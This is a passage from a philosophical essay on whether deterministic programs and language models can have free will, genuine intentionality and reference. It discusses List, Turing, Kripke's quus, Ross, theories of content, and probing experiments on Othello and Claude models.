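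List judges whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we have good reasons to explain it as something that does. For Dennett, being predictable as a believer makes something a believer. List instead treats successful explanations as evidence, just as successful explanations that mention gravity are evidence that gravity exists. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but being able to drive isn't the same as having a licence.

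List believes we already have good reasons to attribute beliefs and goals to many AI systems. Critics object that a language model merely produces text that fits its input statistically. Following the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, List replies that accurate beliefs might help a model predict text, so training could produce them as a by-product. Whether it has done so is largely a question for experiments. List cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and times.

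He argues that agency involves alternative possibilities. When we explain an action by an agent's beliefs and goals, we assume that the agent had several options, assessed them, and chose one on that basis. Political scientists assume this about voters, and an engineer assumes it about a self-driving car when asking why it drove through a junction *instead of* stopping.

An intention causally controls an action only if the agent would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. List's example is raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. A slightly different pattern of firing neurons would also have raised his arm, as long as it still amounted to an intention to vote "yes", so the intention explains the vote better than the exact pattern does. Similarly, the chess program that retreated its queen would have taken the pawn if the queen had counted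 as half a point instead of 9, but a different brand of chip would not have changed its move.

### How a fixed process can leave two options open

Alternative possibilities are the hardest condition for a deterministic program to meet, because its present state and input allow only one next state. Some compatibilists drop this condition. List keeps it and argues that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system.

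A delivery robot might reach a junction where its map shows two equally long roads to the customer. It breaks ties by going left if its clock shows an even number and right if it shows an odd one. The robot's complete physical state is *a1* if the number is even and *a2* if it is odd. In both cases, the robot wants to reach the customer and believes that the roads are equally good. The clock reading is not part of what it wants or believes, so *a1* and *a2* are two ways of being in the same agent state, *A*.

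| Physical state | Agent state it realises | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|
| *a1* (even number) | *A* | *B*: the robot goes left |
| *a2* (odd number) | *A* | *C*: the robot goes right |

Let Next(*x*) be the set of things that can happen next, given only that the system is in state *x*. Then:

```
Next(a1) = {B}
Next(a2) = {C}
Next(A)  = Next(a1) and Next(a2) taken together = {B, C}
```

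Each physical state leads to exactly one result, so the robot is deterministic at the physical level. But its beliefs and goals are compatible with going left and with going right, so both options are open at the level of agents. List concludes that a system can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another, and that free will requires open options only at the level of agents.

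### Is the openness only ignorance?

An incompatibilist will object that this openness is only our ignorance of the physical state. When a coin has landed under a cup, we say that it could be heads or tails, but one side is already facing up. Likewise, if the robot is in *a1*, it will go left. Describing it as being in *A* leaves out the clock, and leaving out a fact doesn't give the robot a choice. The incompatibilist could use van Inwagen's consequence argument to add that the robot has no choice about being in *a1*.

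List answers that our best explanations of agents determine which possibilities matter for free will. If the best explanation of the robot's behaviour treats it as an agent with beliefs and goals, then under that explanation it has two options, even though someone who knew the clock reading could predict that it would go left. In List's view, the deterministic processes underneath are then irrelevant, however much anyone knows about them.

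List is right that the openness isn't merely ignorance, since *a1* and *a2* realise the same beliefs and goals. But the same reasoning applies to dice. If we describe a throw without giving the exact speed and angle, all six results are open, and nobody thinks that the die chooses one. Openness at a higher level is therefore common, and he needs the conditions of agency and control to turn it into choice.

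The robot example shows that control is a problem. The robot has the same beliefs and goals when it goes left as when it goes right, so they can't explain why it goes one way rather than the other, but the clock can. List could reply that the robot first forms an intention to go left, and that this intention controls the turn. But then the clock determines which intention the robot forms, and the robot seems to have no more control over the clock than over a coin toss.

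Choices that aren't ties give List the opposite problem. He dislikes alcoholic drinks and always orders something else, so his friends can predict his choice, but he insists that he could still choose otherwise. Martin Luther reportedly declared that he could "do no other" when the Church asked him to withdraw his criticisms. List says Luther could have withdrawn them, but only by abandoning his values.

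In these cases, the agent's reasons clearly explain the choice, but it is less clear that any other option was open in the way that both roads were open to the robot. If every physical state that realises List's preferences leads to a soft drink, a soft drink is the only member of Next(*A*). List could say that ordering a beer is still possible because he would do it if he wanted to. Many compatibilists understand ability this way, but they don't need two levels of description for it.

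This difficulty matters if thinking requires the freedom to think otherwise, but it doesn't affect the claim that a deterministic program could respond to reasons, as the woman did when she compared her payday with the date her rent was due.

### Chess computers, thermostats and language models

List attributes free will to a system only if treating it as an agent explains it better than not doing so, which makes his conditions harder to meet than they might seem. He thinks that attributing free will to a chess program or a thermostat would be an over-interpretation. A chess program compares the legal moves and picks the one that scores best, but we can explain it equally well as a rule that takes each position on the board to the next one. A thermostat could be said to want the room at 20 degrees, to believe that it is colder, and to choose to turn on the heating, but we can explain it equally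 well as a mechanical device.

List's papers differ on how strong the case for viewing a system as an agent must be. In the first version, he asked whether this view was "explanatorily indispensable". By the August 2025 version, he asked only for good explanatory reasons to adopt it. The weaker wording makes it harder to exclude chess programs, because a program's opponent arguably has good reasons to explain its moves by its goals, even though someone else could explain them without mentioning goals.

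List thinks that we often can't explain people without treating them as agents who make choices, and that the same could be true of a complex enough AI system. This brings back the problem of the observer, because what we find too complex to explain in other ways depends partly on our own abilities. Engineers might one day find a simple mechanical explanation of a system that baffles them now. List could say that this would remove some evidence of the system's free will without removing the free will itself. But then our present inability to explain a system mechanically is weak evidence that it is free.

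List argues that some present AI systems have free will in a practical sense, to the extent that they are best explained as agents with options and control over their actions. He thinks this is less far-fetched than people might expect, but he doesn't name a particular system that has it. He accepts that many systems act only when someone prompts them, and compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant. A military drone that watched a coastline for a long time and responded to threats nobody had defined in advance would show more initiative. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports a bolder conclusion by the researcher Frank Martela, that agents built on language models already have "functional free will".

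List doesn't require a free agent to be conscious. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises him on this point and cites a 2015 study by Joshua Shepherd, in which people attributed free will to robots only if they assumed that the robots were conscious. The study counts somewhat against List, because he appeals to ordinary judgments to support his definition, but it can't show that free will requires consciousness. Searle could also object that List's condition of intentional agency already assumes that a program's states are about something.

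### Turing and the observer's response

Dennett and List both hold that beliefs and choices can exist whether or not anyone notices them. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, reads Turing as believing, by contrast, that intelligence depends partly on how observers respond. She thinks this is why his test measures the judge's reaction, although readers usually assume it measures the machine's behaviour. A machine might fool a gullible judge without behaving much like a person.

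Her main evidence is a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that how intelligent we consider something depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on its properties. The report also contains the first version of his test, which used chess. A mathematician works out a program's moves with pencil and paper, and a poor chess player in another room has to guess whether he is playing against the program or another poor player.

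Proudfoot compares intelligence with colour. On one theory, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. She applies the same idea to computers, and attributes these two principles to Turing:

- A computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average judge who can question it on almost any subject.
- A computer has free will if, in the actual world, it appears to be the ultimate origin of its actions to average educators who are teaching it to generalise from experience.

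Both principles give conditions that are sufficient, but not claimed to be necessary, for thinking or free will. The words "in the actual world" exclude the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up a stored reply for every possible conversation. The list of replies would be too vast to exist. Proudfoot uses "average" educators to mean skilled teachers who don't know how the machine works inside, like the teacher in Turing's proposal for a child machine.

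On this account, an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it, just as an object can be red even though none of its particles is. Proudfoot calls this "response-dependence compatibilism". This view fits what Turing wrote about chance. He remarked in 1950 that people sometimes describe a computer with a random element as having free will, but that he wouldn't use the phrase himself. The next year, he suggested that a roulette wheel or some radium could make a machine appear free, but added that neither was really necessary. A deterministic machine, such as one that uses the digits of π to make its choices, can look random to anyone who doesn't know how it works.

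Jack Copeland instead takes Turing to mean in these passages that such a machine would only give a convincing imitation of free will. Proudfoot replies that Turing was inclined to say that a machine "had originated something" if it did something interesting that nobody had anticipated. She concludes that Turing did not hold the computationalist view that running the right program is enough for having a mind, because if intelligence depends partly on observers, no internal process is enough by itself.

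The comparison with colour breaks down in one respect. A chemist who knows exactly why a tomato reflects red light still sees it as red, but Turing thought that someone who had discovered the rules of a thing's behaviour might stop regarding it as intelligent. He suggested that once we can see cause and effect in a brain, we likewise regard it as doing "unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking. It would be odd to conclude that a person becomes less intelligent when scientists learn more about their brain. It is more natural to think that either the informed observer or the ignorant one is mistaken, which means that whether the person is thinking doesn't depend on how either observer responds.

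## What could make a program's state about something

Searle traces original intentionality to the brain's biology but doesn't explain how biology produces it. If a pattern of voltages can be about Napoleon without anyone interpreting it, as his opponents claim, they also need to explain what makes it about Napoleon rather than about Wellington or nothing.

An explanation of what makes a state about something would be circular if it mentioned beliefs or interpreters. Coelho Mollo and Millière (*The Vector Grounding Problem*, 2023) therefore look for natural relations between internal states and the world that don't already involve meaning. The explanation also has to allow for thoughts about things that don't exist, and for mistakes, since a state that could never be wrong would not represent anything. Philosophers have looked mainly at what causes a state, what evolution or learning selected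 it to do, and what part it plays in reasoning.

### Reliable causes

Smoke carries information about fire whether or not anyone sees it. Fred Dretske made this idea precise in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Roughly, a signal carries the information that something is true if the probability that it is true is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone.

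Programs can easily have states that carry information, or nearly do. Suppose a photo-sorting program keeps a number, H, that rises when its camera faces a horse. If the connection is reliable enough, a causal account can count H as being about horses. It makes no difference to such an account that the program runs on silicon or that rules fix its steps.

If a cow raises H on a dark night, the program seems to have mistaken the cow for a horse. But cows on dark nights are then also among the things that raise H, so perhaps H represents *horse or cow on a dark night*, and the program was right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

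Dretske first answered that what causes a state while the system is learning fixes the state's content, so later causes can be mistakes. Jerry Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, and that a cow in the dark would also have raised H during learning if one had been there. He proposed instead that the wrong causes depend on the right ones. Cows in the dark raise H only because horses do, so they would stop if horses stopped, but horses could still raise H if cows stopped. A program's causal links could depend on each other in this way, though Fodor's condition doesn't explain why they would.

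Unicorns have never caused anything, so a causal account can't rely on past encounters to explain thoughts about them. Fodor appealed instead to laws under which unicorns would cause such thoughts if they existed. That doesn't help with the largest prime number, which could not exist. A causal theorist has to explain that thought as a combination of simpler ones, such as "largest", "prime" and "number". Programs can combine states too, but numbers don't cause anything, so it is hard to see how even the simpler thought of a number could get its content from a cause.

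The causal account also gives content to too many states, because every effect carries information about its cause. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system must also use the state because of the information it carries. A thermometer doesn't meet this condition, because its owner uses the height of the mercury but the thermometer itself does not.

### What selection favoured

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because hearts still exist as a result of past hearts helping their owners survive by pumping. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan applied this idea to what thoughts and sentences are about in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). In teleosemantic accounts like hers, a state represents what natural selection or learning gave it the function of representing.

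Error is then a kind of malfunction. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2023) retells the standard example of a frog with cells in its eye that fire when a fly passes, making the frog strike with its tongue. The cells also fire at a BB pellet. However reliably pellets set the cells off, firing at one is a mistake because pellets never fed any frog.

On this account, a state can be about something without being right most of the time. Millikan's example is the beaver that slaps the water with its tail to warn other beavers. Most slaps may be false alarms, but a slap still means danger, because diving for cover helped earlier beavers only when there was danger.

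Selection can also give content to new combinations. A honeybee's dance can indicate a place that no bee has danced about before, because selection shaped the whole system that relates dances to places. A thought about a two-ton diamond might work similarly. A thought about Poseidon is harder to explain, because nobody's ancestors benefited from detecting him. One could analyse it as a thought about a "god who rules the sea", but then the content of "god" needs an explanation.

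On this account, what a program's state is about depends on the program's history as well as its rules. If a programmer writes a routine to count horses, the routine's function seems to come from her intentions, so its intentionality looks derived. A program that learns from examples is closer to the frog, since training keeps the settings that work.

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact copy of him. The copy has no history, so on a selection-based account its thoughts are about nothing, at least at first. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the same result for a "Swamp LLM", a language model whose random initial settings happen to match those of a trained model exactly. The two models would run the same program and give the same answers, but only the trained one's states would be about anything.

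This view agrees with Searle that running a program isn't enough for content, but for a reason that doesn't exclude trained programs. It also seems hard to believe, because it implies that Swampman could ask for coffee, drink it and complain that it was cold without having a single thought about coffee.

### Role in inference

The meaning of "and" seems to lie in how people reason with it, since the word doesn't stand for an object that could cause anyone to use it. People can infer either half of "It is raining and it is cold" from the whole, and the whole from the two halves. On an inferential account, which applies functionalism to content, other words and states also get their content from the inferences that lead to and from them.

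Such an account suits programs well, because programs move from one state to another by following rules. It also explains how a state could be about Poseidon, whether or not he exists, because the state could lead to conclusions such as "is a god", "rules the sea" and "is the brother of Zeus". According to the blog post *Denotation Without Answerability*, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend a view of this kind about language models, which may learn from text alone how ideas such as "big" and "small" relate to each other.

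Error is more of a problem for an inferential account. Someone who infers "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q" has reasoned badly. But if all the inferences people make determine what they mean, this person means something else by "if", and the inference is correct. The account has to separate the inferences that fix content from those that are mistakes, and a list of the inferences a system makes doesn't do that.

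Inference also seems unable to fix which things in the world a state is about. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets draw the same conclusions from "This is water", but the word "water" refers to a different liquid on each planet. Many philosophers therefore combine inferential role with a causal connection to the world.

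### What an adder computes

Another difficulty for all these accounts is that the physical facts about a system may fit several contents equally well. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of content, and it can arise even in an ordinary circuit.

An 8-bit adder takes two rows of eight binary digits and returns a third. Eight digits can stand for the numbers from 0 to 255. If someone enters 200 and 100, the sum needs a ninth digit, which the circuit has nowhere to put:

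```
    11001000   (200)
  + 01100100   (100)
   ---------
   100101100   (300, which needs nine digits)
    00101100   (44, the eight digits that remain)
```

The adder returns 44. One can say that it adds and has made a mistake, known as an overflow. One can also say that it computes addition modulo 256, which means adding and keeping the remainder after dividing by 256. The answer 44 is then correct, since 300 = 256 + 44.

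Programmers also use a third reading. If the leftmost digit counts as −128 instead of 128, eight digits stand for the numbers from −128 to 127, and 11001000 means −128 + 64 + 8 = −56. The circuit has then worked out that −56 + 100 = 44, which is ordinary addition with no overflow. Entering 100 twice separates the readings in a different way, because the result is 11001000:

| What the circuit computes | First sum | Second sum |
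|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition, 0 to 255 | 200 + 100 = 44, wrong | 100 + 100 = 200, right |
| Addition modulo 256 | 200 + 100 = 44, right | 100 + 100 = 200, right |
| Ordinary addition, −128 to 127 | −56 + 100 = 44, right | 100 + 100 = −56, wrong |

The voltages in a computer are the same however we interpret them, and looking more closely at the parts doesn't help much in settling which interpretation is right. For example, a gate that gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high computes "and" if high means true, but "or" if high means false.

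The causal account helps little here, since the number 300 never caused anything. The inferential account can describe the steps, but they are the same on all three readings. The selection account does better. An answer of 44 for two items at 200 and 100 is a failure if shopkeepers kept using adders of this kind because they totalled prices correctly, but a success if engineers kept them because they produced good checksums, which programs use to detect damaged data.

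But a history of successes may not settle the question. Suppose training produced a circuit like this in a network that never had to handle a sum above 255. Both ordinary addition and addition modulo 256 would explain every success, so nothing in that history would make 44 a mistake. How the rest of the system uses the result could help. Many processors set a marker when a ninth digit is lost, and a program that checks the marker and prints a warning gives us a reason to call the result an error. But the warning counts as a warning only because of how someone or something uses it, so the same question arises again.

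### Kripke's quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke raised this problem for people. Suppose someone has never added any number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant *quus*, which Kripke defined like this:

```
x quus y = x + y,  if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5,      otherwise
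```

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as plus. If they meant quus, they should now say 5. Kripke asks what fact about them makes 125 the right answer.

Kripke argued that even if they were disposed to say 125 all along, that would not settle what they meant. Dispositions are limited too, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before they die. People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, so how someone is disposed to answer doesn't determine how they should answer. Kripke made a similar point about machines, which can break down or run out of parts. He thought that only the designer's intentions could determine which of a machine's behaviours count as malfunctions.

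Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, accepts that a finite record of inputs and outputs fits infinitely many functions, but argues that looking inside a device helps determine which function it computes. He compares two devices that give the product of two numbers. One gets 4 × 7 by adding up four sevens, and the other looks up the answer in a stored table. He holds that only the first is a multiplier, because its procedure would work for any numbers, whereas whoever built the table had to know the products already.

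Looking inside a circuit excludes many strange interpretations. A circuit for quus would need a part that detects numbers of 57 or more, and we could check whether it had one. But Dietrich admits that his method depends on what theorists find understandable and satisfactory, and he holds that a system computes a function only under an interpretation of its states. That may be good enough for computer science, but it doesn't establish that the circuit adds when there are no theorists, which original intentionality would require.

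### Ross's argument

The American philosopher James Ross drew a bold conclusion from such cases in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992). His argument is roughly this:

1. Some thinking is determinate. When people add, they really add, and don't do something that merely agrees with addition so far.
2. No physical process is determinate in this way, because it always fits incompatible functions.
3. So such thinking is not wholly a physical process.

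Ross's second premise is about the physical facts themselves, not our knowledge of them. Even someone who knew every voltage in the adder would find nothing that made it compute addition rather than addition modulo 256. Ross therefore thought that a calculator only simulates addition. If he is right, no program adds, whether or not its steps are random, because running a program is a physical process.

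The obvious reply is that a brain is physical too. It has finitely many neurons, gives finitely many answers in a lifetime, and sometimes makes mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit. If the argument shows that calculators don't add, it seems to show that people don't either, which would be absurd.

Ross accepted the part about brains. He concluded that adding isn't wholly something the brain does, and that people can add because their thought has an immaterial aspect. He considered saying instead that people never really add or reason validly, and only come close. He rejected this because we would have to give up our claim to do mathematics and logic. He also thought the denial was self-defeating, because to deny that anyone ever adds, a person must definitely have addition in mind rather than quaddition, which is already the kind of determinate thought they are denying.

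This answer has some force against the claim that nobody's thoughts have any definite content, but less against the claim that our thoughts are definite *enough*. A shopper who adds two prices doesn't seem to need a mental state that settles the sum of every pair of numbers. If her grasp of addition depends on her training, on the corrections she would accept and on how other people use the word, it may be definite enough for all her purposes without being determinate in Ross's sense.

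An immaterial aspect doesn't obviously solve the problem either, because we would still have to ask what makes an immaterial state one of adding rather than quadding. Kripke considered the idea that meaning addition by "plus" is a unique kind of state that nothing else can explain. He allowed that this might be impossible to refute, but thought it desperate because it left the nature of the state a mystery. Ross needs such a state to do what he says nothing physical can do, but he doesn't explain how it does so.

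Coelho Mollo and Millière regard theories of content as scientific theories, which have to explain how systems behave, and they consider the traditional demand for complete determinacy misguided. A biologist can say that the frog's cells detect prey without deciding whether they represent *fly* or *food*. Ross would not accept this as an account of addition. But his argument separates people from programs only if people think with something that is not physical, so someone who believes that brains do our thinking can't use it against computers.

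### Whether a language model's words refer

Language models raise a more practical version of the question. A model that has only read text might write "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", which is false because Kurt Gödel proved it. But the sentence can only be a false claim about Giuseppe Peano if it refers to him.

Mandelkern and Linzen compare two ways that sentence could appear. Ants might happen to trace it in the sand at a picnic, or a student called Luke might text it just after reading an article that contained only this mistaken claim. The ants' pattern isn't about anyone, but Luke's sentence is about Peano, even though Luke has never met Peano and his only substantial belief about him is true of Gödel instead.

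On Kripke and Putnam's view, Luke refers to Peano because other people's use of the name leads back to Peano through a chain of causes. Speakers can also rely on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if they point at an elm and say "That's a beech", they are wrong, because their word "beech" still refers to beeches. Similarly, the words of a model that has never seen a tree may still refer to trees, because the text it learns from has a history that connects it with trees.

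Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants don't. They don't claim to have proved that the words refer. To test our intuitions, they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for reading and sending text. If Izzy learned to use the screen well, most people would agree that he could refer to Peano.

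The comparison with Izzy is of limited help because he is a human being, and we naturally assume that he wants to get out and means what he writes. A critic doubts that a model wants anything or means what it writes.

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) argues that a word's history alone can't fix its reference. He asks why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Every sample of water anyone has named or drunk also contained oxygen, so both are part of the word's history. Ordinary speakers defer to chemists, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because chemists themselves use the word differently for a warm bath than for an isotope-sensitive experiment.

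He also points out that Kripke's own chain isn't only causal. Kripke thought that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. In Kripke's example, a person without that intention hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark.

Ostertag's point about oxygen is correct, but it applies to human words as much as to a model's. Whatever makes "water" refer to H₂O, perhaps what its early users were trying to name, might already have done so before the model reads the word. The point about intentions is more serious, because it concerns the model's own link in the chain. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated it and replied that the intention can't be very demanding, because children use names successfully without any thoughts about reference or speech communities. They leave open whether a model can have even an undemanding intention,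 and Ostertag agrees that it would help their case if a model could.

*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that an expression can often mean several things, that only the speaker's intention determines which one it means, and that models have no such intentions. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch draws on Kripke to argue that models can use names and kind terms with their usual reference. In reply, *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that the names a model uses belong to human chains of communication, but holds that its outputs can, in a derivative way, have meaning and be true or false.

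*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines "bibliotechnism", the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a printing press or a photocopier. The paper first defends this view against the objection that models write new sentences, arguing that a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. It then raises a harder problem, which is that a model can apparently introduce a new name for a new thing, for example when asked to invent a game and name it. No earlier speaker used the name for that game, so there is no reference to inherit. One explanation would be that the model has beliefs and intentions of its own. Someone who follows Dennett can accept that explanation if it accounts well for the model's behaviour, but Searle would reject it.

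These arguments about words have limited bearing on the original dispute. If a model's words refer because of the speakers it learned from, they may have only derived intentionality, as a printed sentence does. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the words refer, and don't try to settle whether the model itself does.

### Whether training can fix content

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first posted in 2023, final version February 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the stronger claim that a model's *internal states* can be about the world whether or not anyone interprets them. Their account combines causal connections with selection. They don't claim that models think or understand anything.

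The causal requirement is fairly easy to satisfy. A model has never been near enriched uranium, but neither have most people, who know of it only through what others have said and written. The paper treats a model as one more link in that causal chain.

It is harder to show that training gives states the *function* of tracking the world. Models first learn to predict the next word or fragment in a text, and success at that seems to depend only on the text. But developers then train them further. In one method, people choose the better of two answers to the same question, and training makes answers like it more likely. If these people prefer accurate answers, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, training favours internal states that carry information about the facts. Those states then have the function of tracking the facts, and when the model invents something, they fail to do what training selected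 them for.

Cojocariu objects in a reply that a frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry, while a model that gets something wrong only displeases a judge. He argues that the model's connection with the world comes from the people who rate it. In his view, an organism's connection comes before language, as when a cat tracks a mouse or a child gets to know cats before she learns the word. The reply's journal issue is dated 2023, but it cites work from 2026.

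Borrowing from other people's judgments doesn't seem to be a problem by itself. A child whose parents correct her when she calls a fox a dog also learns this way, and her thoughts are still about dogs. But Cojocariu's objection is stronger when the judges are wrong. Suppose they all believe that astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China, and reward the model for agreeing. The judges' beliefs match the truth in most cases, just as adding and adding modulo 256 give the same results for small numbers, so the training history may not be enough to tell whether training selected the model's states for tracking the truth or for tracking the judges' beliefs.

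Some training does separate them. If a model has to write code that passes a test, the judges' opinions don't matter. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer systems that control robots, in which training favours internal states because they help produce a result in the physical world. This is closer to the frog's situation. They also suggest that if models' states do have content, it might be "alien" and not match any human concept.

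A reader of the post replied that engineers tune simple industrial controllers for success too, and asked what the difference was. On a selection-based account, the difference may be only one of degree. Anyone who finds it absurd that a controller's states could be about anything has a reason to reject the account, but its defenders could answer that a state can have very simple content without being a thought.

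### Changing a representation

Experiments can test whether a model uses the information its states carry. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on one with Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board of sixty-four squares and turn over any of their opponent's discs that they trap. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on about 20 million games, which a program had generated by making legal moves at random. The model received only lists of moves, not the rules or the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal about 0.01 per cent of the time.

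The researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent when they used a model with random settings. So training had put information about the board into the model, but the model might not have been using it.

To find out, they changed the model's activity until the probe's output showed a board that differed by one square, then let the model continue. In 1,000 test cases, they compared the moves the model then favoured with the legal moves on the altered board. For boards that could occur in a real game, the change reduced the average number of moves wrongly included or left out from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that could never occur in a real game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

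Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the model encodes the board more simply than it had seemed, recording each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than by colour. They could change a disc from "yours" to "mine" by shifting the model's internal activity in a particular direction, and the predicted moves changed to match. This matters for indeterminacy because it shows that experiments can favour one description of a state over another that fits the same positions.

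Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did something similar with a full-sized language model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Part of the internal activity leading to that answer seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced that part with activity that seemed to represent California, the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

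These results are strong evidence against the idea that such models only repeat memorised strings. To reach their answers, the models use internal states that correspond to the Othello board and, in the question about Dallas, to Texas. So the model, and not only the human reader, connects Dallas with Austin by way of Texas.

But the experiments don't settle what the states are about. The Othello games came from a program that chose moves at random, so they may never have involved a physical board. The model's states might represent positions on an abstract board, or only which moves can follow which in the lists. Either description predicts the results. Likewise, the "Texas" activity might be about a place, or about the way people write when they mention it.

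On Coelho Mollo and Millière's own theory, these experiments alone cannot show that a model's states are about something. They would give exactly the same results on the Swamp LLM, which has an accidental copy of a trained model's settings, but its states would be about nothing because they have no history of selection.

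## Whether a program can think of anything and direct its own thinking

Suppose that training can give a model an internal state that is about Texas. A critic could still object that people can think about anything (freedom of range) and decide for themselves what to think about next (freedom of direction), while a program can only follow its rules and training.

### A universal instrument

In the fifth part of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes proposed two ways to tell a machine from a human being, even if the machine looked exactly like one. One was conversation. He thought a machine could never arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. He allowed that it might utter words that fitted what people did to it, such as asking what you wanted if you touched it in one place and crying out in pain if you touched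 it in another.

The other way was to look at the range of things it could do. A machine might do some things as well as any person, or better, but Descartes expected it to fail at others. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. Reason is a "universal instrument", which serves in every kind of situation.
2. A machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action.
3. In practice, no machine could have enough arrangements for every situation in life.
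4. So no machine could act in all of them as our reason enables us to act.

This argument, unlike Aristotle's argument about an intellect that can think all things, implies that machines will fail at certain tasks, so engineers can test it.

Turing's work of 1936 shows that premise 2 is false. Each of the abstract machines he described has a finite table of rules, such as "in condition 3, on reading a 1, write a 0, move left and go to condition 5". Such a table can be written as a string of symbols. Turing designed a single machine that reads this string from its tape, looks up which rule applies, carries it out on the data elsewhere on the tape, and repeats. The same machine can therefore add or play chess, depending on which table is on its tape. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his conclusion that, speed aside, it is "unnecessary to design various new machines to do various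 computing processes".

Descartes could have restated his argument to apply to programs. One set of parts can do every computing task, but someone still has to write a program for each task, and nobody can foresee every situation. That was a fair objection to MYCIN, an early medical program that diagnosed blood infections almost as well as a human expert but could do nothing else.

The objection that a program can do only the tasks it was programmed for is a poor one against language models. In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, Menuge, who denies that these models have any insight, reports that GPT-4 wrote a version of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes in the form of a Shakespeare play, a task nobody had programmed it for.

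A model may handle a wide range of tasks and still fail at some that most people can do. But such failures matter less than Descartes thought. He held that anything that failed his tests doesn't think, and he accepted that this ruled out animals. Most people now believe that a dog can think about its dinner, although it can't hold a conversation or do most of what a person can. If they are right, something with a limited range may still think, but about fewer things than we do.

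### What recursion explains

The American linguist Noam Chomsky revived Descartes's conversation test in *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966). He held that a theory of the mind must account for three features of ordinary speech. It is unbounded, since people keep producing and understanding sentences that are new to them. It is free of stimulus control, since nothing we can detect around speakers or inside them determines what they will say. It is also appropriate, since what they say usually fits the situation and makes sense to others.

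Chomsky had given a good illustration in 1959, in a review of a book by the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner. Someone looking at a painting might say "Dutch". They might equally say that it clashes with the wallpaper or hangs too low, or ask if you remember last summer's camping trip. The painting is the same in each case, and each remark could be appropriate.

Recursion explains the first feature. A rule is recursive if it can apply to its own results, as the second rule does in this small grammar:

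```
SENTENCE → it rained
SENTENCE → NAME thinks that SENTENCE
NAME     → Ann, Ben or Cora
```

The grammar produces "It rained", "Ann thinks that it rained", "Ben thinks that Ann thinks that it rained", and so on. Using the second rule *n* times gives 3ⁿ possible sentences, or 59,049 for *n* = 10, and there is no largest *n*. A program can follow these rules as well as a person can, up to the limits of its memory, and people have memory limits too.

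Recursion doesn't explain the other two features. The grammar determines which sentences are possible, but not which one a speaker says or when. Chomsky stressed this himself. He thought linguists could describe the rules a speaker knows, but that how people use them remained a mystery.

A program can easily be free from stimulus control if "stimulus" means only the input. The toy program with three topics can respond to the same input by moving to lunch or to horses, depending on its current topic. But Chomsky also excluded control by internal conditions. His claim that no stimulus we can *detect* controls speech may reflect only how little we can detect, and it doesn't rule out that the complete state of a speaker's brain determines the next remark. To deny that the brain's state determines the remark is to claim that the speaker was free to think otherwise, and Chomsky's example of the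 painting gives no evidence for that.

Appropriateness is harder for a program to achieve, because one that picked sentences from the grammar at random would be unbounded and free of stimulus control but would talk nonsense. Language models usually produce remarks that fit the conversation, so a program can have this feature too, as far as anyone can judge from outside. This ability comes mostly from training on what people say in different situations, not from recursion.

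### Numbers that nobody can single out

Being able to produce an unlimited number of sentences isn't the same as being able to think about any object whatever. Nobody has the second ability, if we take the words literally.

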